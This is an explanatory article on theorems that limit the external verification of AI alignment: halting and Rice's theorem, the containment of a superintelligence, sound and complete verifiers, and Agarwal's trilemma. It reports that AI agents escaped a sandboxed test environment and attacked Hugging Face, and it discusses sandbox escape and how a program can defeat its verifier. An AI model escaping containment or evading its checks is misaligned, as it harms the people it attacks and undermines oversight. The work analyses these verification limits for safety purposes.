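# Impossibility results for the external verification of AI alignment

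## What it means to verify alignment from outside

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to reliably pursue the objectives people intend for it. Verifying alignment is the separate task of examining a system to determine whether it meets a stated requirement. The verifier may be someone who did not build the system, or a builder who does not trust the result. Between 2024 and 2026, several authors used theorems to argue that no procedure can verify the alignment of advanced AI as well as people would want. Critics replied that the theorems prove less than the papers' titles suggest. Both sides use the same few definitions and two old results from the theory of computation.

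Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, uses a simple example. An AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper decides before each one runs whether to allow it. The rule is that a program must never open the safe. One program goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, checks whether each is the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one that is not. Goldbach's conjecture, still open when Pérez-Acle wrote, is that no such number exists. The program is therefore safe if and only if the conjecture is true, regardless of what anyone knows.

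There is good evidence that the program is safe. Mathematicians have found no counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture below 4 × 10¹⁸, and when Pérez-Acle ran the program for a million steps, the safe stayed shut. But such evidence can mislead. A companion program, which opens the safe when it finds a square of at least one million, keeps the safe shut for a thousand steps and then violates the rule at step 1,001. Certifying the Goldbach program would require a proof of the conjecture.

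A system can be aligned without anyone having good evidence that it is, and good evidence can exist even when no procedure can certify alignment. The impossibility theorems concern certification and do not show that any system is misaligned. *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) explicitly states that the results leave open whether people can build well-behaved systems.

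### Soundness, completeness and tractability

In traditional formal verification, as *Sciduction* (Seshia, 2012) describes it, a verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check, and returns yes or no. A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates the property. Some tools also supply a proof with a "yes".

An external verifier, in what follows, is a procedure V, separate from the AI system, that examines the system and says whether it meets a specification. The specification φ is the precise statement of the requirement. Write F for the class of systems that V might have to judge, and A for the members of F that meet φ. Three properties of V then matter:

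- Soundness: for every s in F, if V(s) = certify, then s ∈ A.
- Completeness: for every s in F, if s ∈ A, then V(s) = certify.
- Tractability: there is a polynomial p such that, for every s in F, V stops within p(|s|) steps, where |s| is the size of the system.

If C is the set of systems that V certifies, soundness means C ⊆ A and completeness means A ⊆ C. A verifier with both properties certifies exactly the systems in A.

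Soundness, completeness and tractability are each trivial to achieve alone. A verifier that rejects every system is sound because it never certifies a bad one, and a verifier that approves every system is complete. Both are also fast, so each has two of the three properties, but neither is useful. The difficulty is in achieving soundness and completeness together, and Agarwal's "trilemma" is the claim that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable.

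Useful verifiers usually give up some completeness. For example, a verifier might certify a program if its code contains no instruction to open the safe, and otherwise return no verdict. This check is sound and very fast, but it returns no verdict on programs that contain the instruction but never reach it. Pérez-Acle measured how much completeness the check loses on small finite models, where exact answers are available. It certified no unsafe models, and it certified 71.9% of the safe ones when the models had three states and 47.3% when they had five.

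A certificate is finite evidence that a system meets its specification, and it must be checkable by a procedure that always stops. A set is confirmable if finite evidence can confirm each of its members, though it may never rule out a non-member. The programs that open the safe form a confirmable set. The evidence is the number of the step at which the safe opens, and anyone can check it by running the program that far. The undecidability of the halting problem implies that the safe programs, those that never open the safe, do not form a confirmable set.

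All of this makes the large assumption that φ is given. Agarwal doubts that anyone can write down a φ that captures alignment, because human values are hard to formalise completely, but assumes one for the sake of argument. In the theorems, "aligned" therefore means "meets φ", and a certificate is only as good as the φ it is based on. Ordinary engineering has the same problem. Seshia remarks that industrial specifications are rarely complete and sometimes inconsistent, so deciding when verification is finished often means deciding whether the engineers have written down enough properties, and the right ones.

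"Complete" in that last remark describes the specification, but the literature also uses the word in several other senses that are easy to confuse. The first version of Agarwal's paper, from March 2026, named its three main properties soundness, generality and tractability, and "generality" combined completeness with the requirement that the certificate cover every possible input. The May revision calls this property "completeness" but still includes the requirement about inputs. The first version's introduction also described soundness as excluding both false positives and false negatives, but the formula printed next to it, V(θ) = aligned ⇒ A\*(θ) ≥ 1 − δ, excludes only false positives, and the formula is the one to follow. Here θ stands for the system's parameters, A\* is an alignment score between 0 and 1, and δ is a tolerance.

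Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can certify a highly expressive AI "infallibly, completely, and tractably", which roughly matches soundness, completeness and tractability. The paper also relies on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, where "complete" instead describes a formal system whose axioms and rules can prove or refute every sentence in its language. These two kinds of completeness are properties of different things, but they are connected, because a verifier that certifies only what it can prove from incomplete axioms may fail to certify systems that are safe. "Turing-complete" uses the word in a third sense, to describe a language or machine that can express any computation.

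### What the verifier can see, and what it must cover

A verifier with black-box access can only submit inputs and read outputs, while one with white-box access can also read the system's code or weights. Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper has white-box access. It knows the rule, can read the program and can run it for any length of time. One of the two main theorems in Agarwal's revised paper concerns a verifier that only submits queries.

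An impossibility result for white-box verifiers, which can read a system's code, also holds for black-box verifiers, which can only run the system, because a white-box verifier can always ignore the code and just run the system too. The reverse does not hold, because a proof that relies on hiding the code does not rule out methods that inspect it. Suppose a verifier must check that a program never opens a safe, and the program accepts any whole number as input. A black-box verifier that has tried a thousand numbers, however well chosen, cannot exclude that some other number opens the safe. A verifier that reads the code may see at once that it contains no instruction to open the safe.

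Guarantees also differ in which inputs they cover. Agarwal writes the verification problem as deciding whether a property φ(x, f(x)) holds for all x in D, where f is the system and D is a set of inputs. If D contains every input the system could receive, it is the full input domain. Otherwise it is a bounded domain, such as a test set or the ranges of numerical values within which the designers expect inputs to fall. Even a finite full domain can be far too large to enumerate. A model that reads 1,000 tokens (chunks of text) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of that length alone.

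A sound certificate for a bounded domain can still cover too little of what the system will meet in deployment. Agarwal thinks making sure the domain matches deployment is harder than the verification itself.

Running time needs a bound as well. The Goldbach program takes no input, but it may run forever, so running it may never settle whether it opens the safe. If the rule becomes "do not open the safe within the first T steps", running the program for T steps gives the answer. This is easier to check than the original rule, but a program that passes could still open the safe after step T.

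### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly for every case in finite time. The standard example is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program eventually stops on a given input.

All programs can be numbered, so that a program can take another program's number as its input. Suppose a program D takes two numbers e and w, always stops, and correctly determines whether program e halts on input w. Then we can build a program G that runs D(n, n) on input n, loops forever if D returns "halts", and stops if D returns "does not halt". G also has a number, g. When G runs on input g, it loops forever if D(g, g) returns "halts" and stops if D(g, g) returns "does not halt". D is wrong in both cases, so no such D exists.

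If a program halts, we can confirm it by running the program and waiting. No procedure can confirm non-halting for every program that runs forever. If one existed, we could alternate its steps with those of the program until one of them settled whether the program halts, and this combination would be D, which is impossible.

Henry Gordon Rice extended this from halting to nearly every question about what programs do. A semantic property depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written. "Returns the square of its input" is semantic. "Has at most 100 states", an example from Gumbau Mezquita, is structural, and a verifier can check it by counting. Formally, each program x computes a partial function φₓ (the subscript distinguishes it from the specification φ), which is undefined on inputs where the program never halts. A semantic property is a set P of such functions, and it is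 non-trivial if P contains φₓ for some programs x but not for all. By Rice's theorem, the set {x : φₓ ∈ P} is undecidable for every non-trivial P.

The proof turns any decider for P into a decider for halting. Consider the function that is undefined everywhere, which a program that always loops computes. Assume it is not in P. (If it is, work with the complement of P, since a decider for one becomes a decider for the other by swapping its answers.) Because P is non-trivial, some program b computes a function that is in P. Now take any program e and input w whose halting is in question, and write a new program t:

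1. On input j, t first runs e on w and throws away the result.
2. Then t runs b on j and returns what b returns.

If e halts on w, t gets past the first step on every input and behaves exactly like b, so its function is in P. If e does not halt on w, t never gets past the first step, so its function is the one that is undefined everywhere, which is not in P. Therefore t has the property exactly when e halts on w. Writing t only requires pasting text together, which always finishes. An algorithm that decided P for every program could therefore be used to decide halting for every program and input, which is impossible.

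Rice's theorem in this form concerns the function a program computes, and opening a safe is an action, so strictly the theorem does not cover the running example, but the same construction does. A program can first run e on w, with no access to the safe, and then open the safe only if that run finishes. This program never opens the safe, and so is safe, exactly when e never halts on w. Since non-halting is not confirmable, safety is not confirmable either.

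By Rice's theorem, for any non-trivial semantic property, every candidate verifier gives a wrong answer or none on some program. Each verifier fails on infinitely many programs, because anyone could repair a finite list of failures with a lookup table. But no single program defeats every verifier, since either the procedure that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no" is right about it, although nobody may know which. F here is the class of all programs in a Turing-complete language, so critics object that the theorem may have little bearing on the one system somebody wants to deploy. The theorem also does not apply to a verifier that is allowed to abstain.

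Rice's theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that some instance defeats the method, but not how common such instances are. Pérez-Acle's simulations indicate how far the worst case can lie from the typical one. Pérez-Acle drew 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, and checked how often a short test run wrongly cleared a program that would later open the safe. Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test wrongly cleared 30.2%, a 16-step test 2.9% and a 32-step test 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical".

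That is fair for programs drawn at random, but AI systems are not made that way, and Pérez-Acle says that a different distribution would give different rates. Someone writing a program to outlast the test can make it wait for as many steps as they like.

### Questions that are decidable but too slow

Many verification questions about finite systems are decidable but can take too long to answer. Complexity theory sorts such questions by how the running time of the best algorithm grows with the size of the input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* defines the worst-case time of an algorithm at size n as the largest number of steps it takes on any input of that size, so claims about running time are also worst-case claims. Polynomial growth, such as n², conventionally counts as feasible, and exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, does not. At n = 60, 2ⁿ already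 exceeds the age of the universe in seconds.

The papers on alignment verification refer to four classes of yes-or-no problems. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those where every "yes" answer has short evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, and coNP contains those where every "no" answer has such evidence. PSPACE contains those that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. A problem is hard for a class if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in the class. A problem is NP-complete or coNP-complete if it belongs to that class and is hard for it.

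Verification over a finite domain often has the form of a coNP problem. Das Gupta's lecture notes, *Introduction to Complexity Theory* (2015), begin the definition of NP with "there exists" and that of coNP with "for all". The statement "the system meets φ on all inputs" has the second form, and a single bad input refutes it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Yao that checking a strict safety requirement can be coNP-complete, and Agarwal's claim that checking alignment is NP-hard for feed-forward networks (those that pass each input through their layers once, without loops). The difference between the two labels matters little for tractability, because a fast algorithm for deciding whether a bad input exists also decides whether none exists. The same paper notes that such results do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

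These hardness results are also conditional, unlike undecidability results. The argument that an NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm assumes that P and NP are different. Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has published a proof. The Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (3 December 2026) still ranked the question as the biggest open problem in mathematics. If P equalled NP, NP-hardness would no longer be grounds for calling a problem intractable, but the halting problem would remain undecidable and Rice's theorem would still hold.

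## The case that no procedure can check every system

Researchers applied the halting problem to AI safety several years before the recent papers on alignment. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) considered containing a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds, by checking in advance whether running it would harm anyone. They argued that no algorithm could do this check, even if programmers could write perfectly reliable control strategies in a precise language.

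### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues split containment into two functions. Harm(R, D) takes a program R and an input D, which represents the state of the world, and returns true if running R on D would harm humans. Control(R, D) blocks the run if Harm returns true and allows it otherwise. Control is trivial to write once Harm exists, so containment depends on whether any algorithm can compute Harm for every R and D.

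Suppose an algorithm computes Harm in every case. Let HaltHarm be a program that takes a Turing machine T and an input I, runs T on I, and then runs HarmHumans, a routine that harms humans and takes a finite time. Running T harms nobody, because a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world, so HaltHarm does harm exactly when T halts on I. The algorithm could therefore solve the halting problem. No algorithm can do that, so no algorithm computes Harm in every case.

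The proof relies on two conditions. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) states both explicitly in proving the same result for programs that escape from a sandbox (an isolated environment for running untrusted code). First, at least one program must be able to break the rule, since otherwise every program is safe and the question is trivial. Second, running another computation first must neither break the rule nor prevent the later violation. The rule "do not open the safe within the first million steps" fails the second condition, because a long preliminary computation delays the opening until after the deadline.

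noeticengines (2023), in *The hard problem of hard alignment*, applied the construction to a language model that must never advocate violence. The model simulates a Turing machine, writes a harmless sentence about each step, and writes a sentence advocating violence if the machine halts. An algorithm that could tell, for every language model and prompt, whether such a sentence would ever appear would again solve the halting problem. The "language model" in this proof only has to be a program that outputs text. Getting a real model to behave this way would take more work, as the post acknowledges.

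Alfonseca and colleagues apply the theorem to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence can simulate any Turing machine on any input and that its language contains at least one operation that harms humans. They conclude that nobody can compute whether it will do harm. But the theorem concerns a checker that has to handle every program, and a particular machine could satisfy the assumption and still be easy to check. For example, a program could simulate whatever Turing machine its users describe, print the result and never call the harmful operation. It would harm nobody on any input, so a checker for that one program could always return false. HaltHarm is hard to check because it does harm once the simulation stops, and the assumption doesn't imply that a superintelligence behaves like that.

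The same paper wrongly describes Rice's theorem as covering any non-trivial property of a Turing machine, and infers that nobody could decide whether a machine is superintelligent. The theorem covers only semantic properties, and being "intelligent" or "contained" may not be one. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) argues in response that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether an algorithm can decide such traits. This objection does not affect the theorem about Harm, because its proof reduces the halting problem to the problem of deciding harm without using Rice's theorem.

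Iyad Rahwan, one of the co-authors, said in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that the difficulty "makes the containment algorithm unusable". The 2021 paper more cautiously compares containment to checking source code, where engineers make progress with approximate answers, and expects at best "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". This passage does not appear in the preprint that Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) circulated under the same title. The preprint's abstract calls containment impossible, while the 2021 abstract says this of "total containment". The positive error rate applies only to a checker that must always answer. A checker that may abstain can avoid errors entirely, but it leaves some harmless programs unsettled.

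### Prohibitions, secrets and answers

Pérez-Acle starts from the same construction, credits it to Alfonseca and colleagues, and asks in which direction each kind of rule fails. The gatekeeper works from a rulebook, which is a procedure V(p, c) that always stops and determines whether c counts as a certificate for program p. One rulebook might certify compliance and another might certify violations. A rulebook is exact for a set of programs if every member has a certificate and no other program does, and a set has an exact rulebook if and only if it is confirmable. Pérez-Acle considers three rules:

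- Safety: the program never performs a forbidden operation, such as opening the safe.
- Confidentiality: the program receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and publishes the same sequence of values in both cases.
- Responsiveness: for every natural number it receives as input, the program eventually returns an answer.

For safety, a procedure can confirm every violation, but no procedure can confirm every case of compliance. For confidentiality and responsiveness, no procedure can do either. The proof uses five small programs, in each of which compliance depends on whether a computation e halts on an input w.

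| What the program does | If e never halts on w | If e halts on w | What is not confirmable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs e on w, then opens the safe | Safe | Unsafe | Safety |
| Runs e on w, then publishes the secret bit | Publishes nothing, so complies | Leaks the secret | Confidentiality |
| If the secret is 0, publishes 0; if it is 1, runs e on w and then publishes 0 | Publishes only when the secret is 0, so leaks it | Publishes 0 either way, so complies | Leaking |
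| On input n, runs e on w for n steps; loops forever if e has halted, otherwise answers 0 | Answers every input | Fails on all large enough n | Responsiveness |
| On any input, runs e on w, then answers 0 | Answers nothing | Answers every input | Unresponsiveness |

In each row, the program has the property in the last column exactly when e never halts on w. A procedure that could confirm the property for every program that has it could therefore confirm every case of non-halting, which is impossible.

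If a program publishes 0 when the secret is 0 and 1 when the secret is 1, a short record of the two runs proves the leak. The program in the third row leaks by staying silent, and this leak is not confirmable because Pérez-Acle's observer cannot tell a silent program that has finished from one that is still working. If only a clash between two published values counted as a leak, every leak would be confirmable and confidentiality would behave like safety. But that narrower rule would permit a program that publishes a value only when the secret is 0, which gives the secret away.

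If a rule had two exact rulebooks, one for compliance and one for violations, the gatekeeper could decide every case by searching for both kinds of certificate at once until it found one. Randomness does not help either. If a checker that flips coins gave the right answer with probability at least 2/3 on every program, an ordinary algorithm could simulate all sequences of coin flips of increasing length until one answer had more than half of the total probability. That answer would always be right.

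Requiring programs to halt on every input still does not make compliance checkable in general. Suppose every program returns 0 or 1 on each natural number, and complies only if it always returns 0. Given a program e and an input w, Pérez-Acle builds a program that returns 1 on input n if e halts on w within n steps, and 0 otherwise. This program complies exactly when e never halts on w. It halts on every input itself, so the difficulty comes from the infinite number of inputs.

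### Why "never" is harder to establish than "at some point"

Kang and Kim attribute the asymmetry to the logical form of the statements. Let R(a, w) be a relation that an algorithm can check in finite time, where a is a problem and w a candidate answer. A Σ1 statement has the form "there is a w such that R(a, w)", and a single example proves it. A Π1 statement has the form "for every w, R(a, w)". A single counterexample refutes it, but a finite list of successes proves it only if the list is known to include every w.

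To put safety in this form, let Viol(P, x, s) mean that program P breaks the rule within s steps on input x. Anyone can check this by running P for s steps. "P is unsafe" means that Viol(P, x, s) is true for some x and s, which is a Σ1 statement. "P is safe" means that Viol(P, x, s) is false for all x and s, which is a Π1 statement. A finite run can therefore refute safety but cannot establish it, while a proof can establish it because it covers every run.

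Responsiveness is more complex, because for every input there must be some step at which the program answers. Statements of this "for every, there is" form are called Π2. Pérez-Acle proves that confidentiality is at the same level, since each value published in one run must eventually appear in the other. A hypothetical device that could correctly determine whether any given program halts would decide safety, but it would not decide responsiveness or confidentiality.

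The Goldbach program from the previous section has the Π1 form because it is safe if and only if every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Pérez-Acle adds that no rulebook can certify the program unless someone proves the conjecture. This is not strictly true, because a rulebook that lists only this program as safe is sound if the conjecture is true. But without a proof, nobody could know that the rulebook is sound.

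A new proof can make a program certifiable without any change to the program. Consider a program that searches the even numbers above 2 and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Every prime has one prime factor, so this program is safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true, but its safety is easier to prove. According to *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved in September 2026 that no such even number exists, which makes the program safe, and the proof passed a check in the proof language Lean. Goldbach's conjecture itself remained open.

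Pérez-Acle suggests that the Collatz conjecture would serve as well as Goldbach's, but it has a different form. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number, and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. A program that searches for a counterexample can detect a sequence that repeats without reaching 1, but not one that grows forever, because at every stage the sequence might still come back down. The program could therefore be safe even if the conjecture is false. Collatz fits responsiveness better, because a program that follows the sequence from its input and answers on reaching 1 is responsive exactly when the conjecture is true.

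Kang and Kim use the contrast between Σ1 and Π1 statements to compare AI-written proofs with a security failure. "This sentence has a proof" is Σ1, so one checked proof settles it. Their mathematical example, from OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts, is a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The full Riemann hypothesis is stronger. In November, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* covered an AI proof of it, which mathematicians were racing to verify, and the emergence of a human proof. Kang and Kim's security example is from July 2026, when agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped an isolated test environment through its package registry, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents combined vulnerabilities that no test had covered.

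The July escape shows how little a clean test record can establish. It is not an example of undecidability, because the environment was one particular system and a better analysis might have found its weak point.

Kang and Kim prove that no AI model, however strong, can guide a verifier past the limit, even though models have become good at finding both proofs and exploits. Suppose a model proposes candidate exploits for a program, a checker tests each one, and a stopping rule determines when the system gives up and answers "safe". Every exploit that passes the check is genuine. But as long as the model and the stopping rule are computable, the system answers "safe" for infinitely many unsafe programs. If it did so for only finitely many, a table could correct those answers, and the corrected system would decide safety for every program, which is impossible. A better model finds more exploits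 in the time available, but failing to find one still doesn't prove that none exists.

### Which rules finite evidence can confirm

Pérez-Acle generalises from the three examples to every rule that depends only on what a program visibly does, meaning the operations it performs, the values it publishes and the answers it returns. A finite record lists some visible events on finitely many inputs. A program extends the record if its behaviour on each of those inputs begins with the recorded events, whatever it does afterwards. The theorem is that a set C of programs is confirmable if and only if some algorithm can list a collection B of finite records such that

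C = {p : p extends some record in B}.

If such a collection exists, we can confirm membership by running the program on the recorded inputs until its behaviour matches a record. The converse requires showing that every confirmable set has two properties.

- Doing more never takes a program out of the set. Suppose p is in C, while q does everything p does and then something more, and is not in C. Write a program that behaves like p while running e on w in the background, and that carries on like q if e halts. This program is in C exactly when e never halts on w, so confirming membership in C would confirm non-halting.
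- Some finite part of a member's behaviour is already enough for membership. Suppose p is in C, but no program that shows only a finite part of p's behaviour is. Write a program that copies p until e halts on w and then goes silent, and that does nothing at all on input n if e halts within n steps. If e never halts, this program behaves like p and is in C. If e halts, it shows only a finite part of p's behaviour and is not in C. Confirming membership would again confirm non-halting.

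"Has opened the safe" has both properties. "Never opens the safe" lacks the first, because a program that has not yet opened the safe may still do so. "Answers every input" lacks the second, because a finite record covers only finitely many inputs.

Every program's record extends the empty record of a program that runs forever and never does anything visible. By the theorem, any confirmable set that contains this silent program must therefore contain every program. So if some programs keep a rule about visible behaviour and others break it, the group that includes the silent program is not confirmable. The silent program complies with a prohibition, so compliance with a prohibition is not confirmable in general. Violations of a duty to answer are not confirmable either, because the silent program violates that duty.

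Some requirements pass the test. A finite record can establish that a program "calls the audit hook on input 0" or publishes a signed attestation before it acts, and Pérez-Acle recommends writing requirements in this form where possible. These requirements are weaker, however, because a program can call the audit hook and then open the safe.

### The safe programs that a rulebook omits

Since the safe programs are not confirmable, every sound rulebook for safety must omit infinitely many of them. If it omitted only finitely many, adding them would make the rulebook exact, and the safe programs would then be confirmable. Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct one of the omitted programs from the rulebook.

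The construction uses Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets a program use its own complete code. Given a sound rulebook V for safety, let q be a program that tries c = 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds a certificate c for q that V accepts, and then opens the safe. If V accepted any certificate for q, q would open the safe, and V would have certified an unsafe program, which is impossible because V is sound. The search therefore never ends and the safe stays shut, so q is safe even though V accepts no certificate for it.

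The program q consists of V's code and a fixed amount of extra code, so a rulebook of n bits omits a safe program of n + O(1) bits, where O(1) is a constant that does not depend on V. In Pérez-Acle's simulations, the extra code was just under 950 characters. Adding q to the rulebook gives a slightly longer rulebook that is still sound, but the same construction then produces a new program that the longer rulebook omits.

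Pérez-Acle proves similar results for both sides of confidentiality and responsiveness, but the first version of the paper, of 11 November 2026, has a small error in the proof for responsive programs. There, q is supposed to search for its own certificate, loop forever if it finds one and return 0 otherwise. If there is no certificate, the search never ends, so q never returns 0 and is not responsive. The theorem still holds, because the proof works if q tries only the certificates from 0 to n on input n, a small change that is not in the paper. If the rulebook accepted some certificate c, q would loop forever on every n ≥ c, and the rulebook would have certified an unresponsive program. A sound rulebook therefore accepts no certificate for q, and q returns 0 on every input.

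Alfonseca and colleagues make a related point with busy beavers. An n-state busy beaver is an n-state Turing machine that starts on a blank tape and leaves as many marks as any such machine can before halting. No single algorithm can recognise busy beavers for every n, although one exists for each fixed n. These algorithms must become more complex without limit as n grows. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof, but the general problem is undecidable.

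The omitted program q only searches for its own certificate, so a gatekeeper loses little by refusing it. q also cannot cause a sound rulebook to certify a dangerous program, so the theorem limits completeness but not soundness. The theorem does not establish how many useful programs a good rulebook has to omit. A verifier that must give a verdict on every program before a deadline is worse off because, as Pérez-Acle also proves, a program can run the verifier on itself and do the opposite of the verdict.

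### Systems too complex to certify

Another version of the argument uses Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a billion zeros has low complexity because a very short program prints it, while the results of a billion coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a billion. Programs and neural network weights are also strings, so they have a complexity.

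Take the policy that a cryptographic key x must not be compressible to less than half its length |x|, so that K(x) ≥ |x|/2. Nearly all long random keys comply. Now suppose that a sound verifier with n bits of code certifies at least one key that is m bits long or longer. A program can then go through all such keys and all possible certificates until the verifier accepts a pair, and print the key. This program needs the verifier's code, the number m and a fixed amount of extra code, or at most n + 2 log₂ m + c bits for some constant c. Since the verifier is sound, the key it prints has complexity at least m/2. Therefore

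m/2 ≤ n + 2 log₂ m + c,

which is false once m is large enough. Beyond a certain length, the verifier cannot certify any key at all, although nearly all of them comply and it has unlimited time. This is a form of Gregory Chaitin's incompleteness theorem, and Pérez-Acle places the omission result in the same tradition.

Every sound verifier for the key policy has a complexity threshold above which it can certify no compliant system. This is not true of every sound verifier for the rule about the safe. Only finitely many strings have a complexity below any given bound, so a verifier that certifies infinitely many systems must certify some of arbitrarily high complexity. One such verifier is a check, a few lines long, that certifies every program with no instruction to open the safe. It passes even a program that carries a trillion random digits. All sound verifiers for a policy have such a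 threshold only if no algorithm can list infinitely many compliant systems.

A weaker statement does hold for the safe and for every other rule under which compliance is not confirmable. A sound verifier omits infinitely many compliant systems, so some of the omitted systems are arbitrarily complex. This follows directly from the earlier results and does not mean that complexity causes the omissions. Nobody can yet justify certifying the Goldbach program, which is a few lines long, while the program with a trillion random digits passes immediately. For policies such as "take no forbidden action" or "leak no secret", what matters is whether compliance depends on the complex part of the system. In a trained network it may well depend on billions of weights, which would make verification hard in practice, but the complexity theorem does not prove that it must.

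### What the authors do not claim

None of these authors claims that every program is unverifiable. Alfonseca and colleagues note that people can still predict whether some programs halt, even though they cannot do so for every program. They add that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee and are confident, for practical purposes, that none will start a nuclear war. They are unsure whether the same confidence would be reasonable for a superintelligence, and they accept that computability theory cannot answer the question. noeticengines also rejects giving up, arguing that most alignment researchers aim to make bad behaviour unlikely across a wide range of situations, which the theorem does not rule out.

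Kang and Kim state that a particular program can have a proof of safety. The usual method is to find an invariant, a property that holds in every starting state, that every step preserves, and that rules out a violation. By induction, the program is then safe on every input for any number of steps. Not every safe program has such a proof within a given theory, and no rule determines when to stop looking for one.

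They add that even a successful proof depends on four conditions it does not establish. The proof checker must accept only valid proofs, the theory behind it must be consistent, the specification must capture what people mean by safety, and the mathematical model must match the deployed system. The first condition has failed in practice. In 2026, Lean's developers fixed several bugs that could have let its checker accept invalid proofs, including three found by AI testing. The theory needs only to be consistent because safety is Π1. If a theory proved an unsafe program safe, it could also prove the program unsafe by working through the run that breaks the rule, so it would be inconsistent.

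Pérez-Acle acknowledges that the model's forbidden operation is one specified event and not a general account of harm, that its confidentiality rule involves a single secret bit, and that its responsiveness rule does not depend on whether the answers are any good. The theorems also do not show how common the problematic programs are. According to Pérez-Acle, the main theorems apply to a deployed agent only if the agent can submit code in a language that expresses every computation, with no fixed limit on running time; the rule concerns what the code visibly does and not how it is written; and every verdict needs evidence that a machine can check. Even then, a gatekeeper that does not have to admit every safe program can work from a restricted list whose members are all safe.

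## The case that soundness, completeness and tractability cannot be had together

The results in the previous section allow the verifier unlimited time and concern programs that may run forever. A feed-forward neural network always finishes, so the halting problem does not arise for it. Agarwal's trilemma, the claim that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable all at once, extends to such networks.

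Between March and May 2026, Agarwal retitled the paper and changed much of the proof, but not the conclusion. The March version relied on seven assumptions and three separate barriers, and the revision has two assumptions and two theorems.

### The definitions and the two theorems

A system is a function f_θ, usually a neural network, with parameters θ. The verifier V receives θ and returns a verdict. Completeness here means that V certifies every aligned system and that its verdict covers the full input domain.

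One theorem states that, if P ≠ NP, no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial time. Such a verifier would have to decide exactly whether φ(x, f_θ(x)) holds for every x. For networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, this is NP-hard even when φ is a simple linear limit on the output, a result Agarwal takes from a 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues. A polynomial-time verifier of this kind would therefore make P equal to NP.

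The March version adds that the number of linear regions, the pieces of the input space on which a ReLU network is a linear function, grows exponentially with depth. This is true, but having many regions does not by itself make verification hard. The function ReLU(x₁) + … + ReLU(xₙ) has 2ⁿ linear regions, but it is easy to see that its maximum is n when every input lies between 0 and 1. The theorem therefore has to rely on the NP-hardness result.

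The assumption that P ≠ NP is still unproved. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had released proofs of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on the same day in November. This algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials. Researchers had regarded it since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, but it does not imply P ≠ NP, so Agarwal's theorem remains conditional.

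The other theorem concerns information and does not depend on P ≠ NP. It assumes that V can only submit queries, and that for any finite set S of queries there are an aligned system and a misaligned system that give the same answers on S. Let V examine the aligned system, and let S be the queries it makes. If V is complete, it certifies this system. It then also certifies the misaligned one, because it makes the same queries and gets the same answers, so V is unsound.

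Either theorem would be enough to establish the trilemma for the verifiers it covers. Proving that two of the properties rule out the third is the same as proving that no verifier has all three, whichever two are chosen. The March version treats the three choices as separate cases, each with its own lemma, which makes the result look as if it needed three barriers.

### What each pair allows

Agarwal calls the result a trilemma because any two of the properties are supposed to be achievable together, and gives a procedure for each pair.

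| Properties kept | Property given up | Procedure | Where current methods fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness and completeness | Tractability | Exact solvers such as Reluplex and Marabou, which can take exponential time | Full verification of moderate-sized networks against linear specifications |
| Soundness and tractability | Completeness | A certificate for a bounded set of inputs | Bounded verification, with red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) to help choose the bound |
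| Completeness and tractability | Soundness | Tests on randomly drawn inputs | Benchmarks, bias audits and the reward scores used in training from human feedback |

The pair in the first row, soundness and completeness, is possible only for finite systems. The March version also considers transformers, the networks behind language models, under conditions that make them Turing-complete. Rice's theorem then rules out a verifier that is both sound and complete for these transformers, even with unlimited time.

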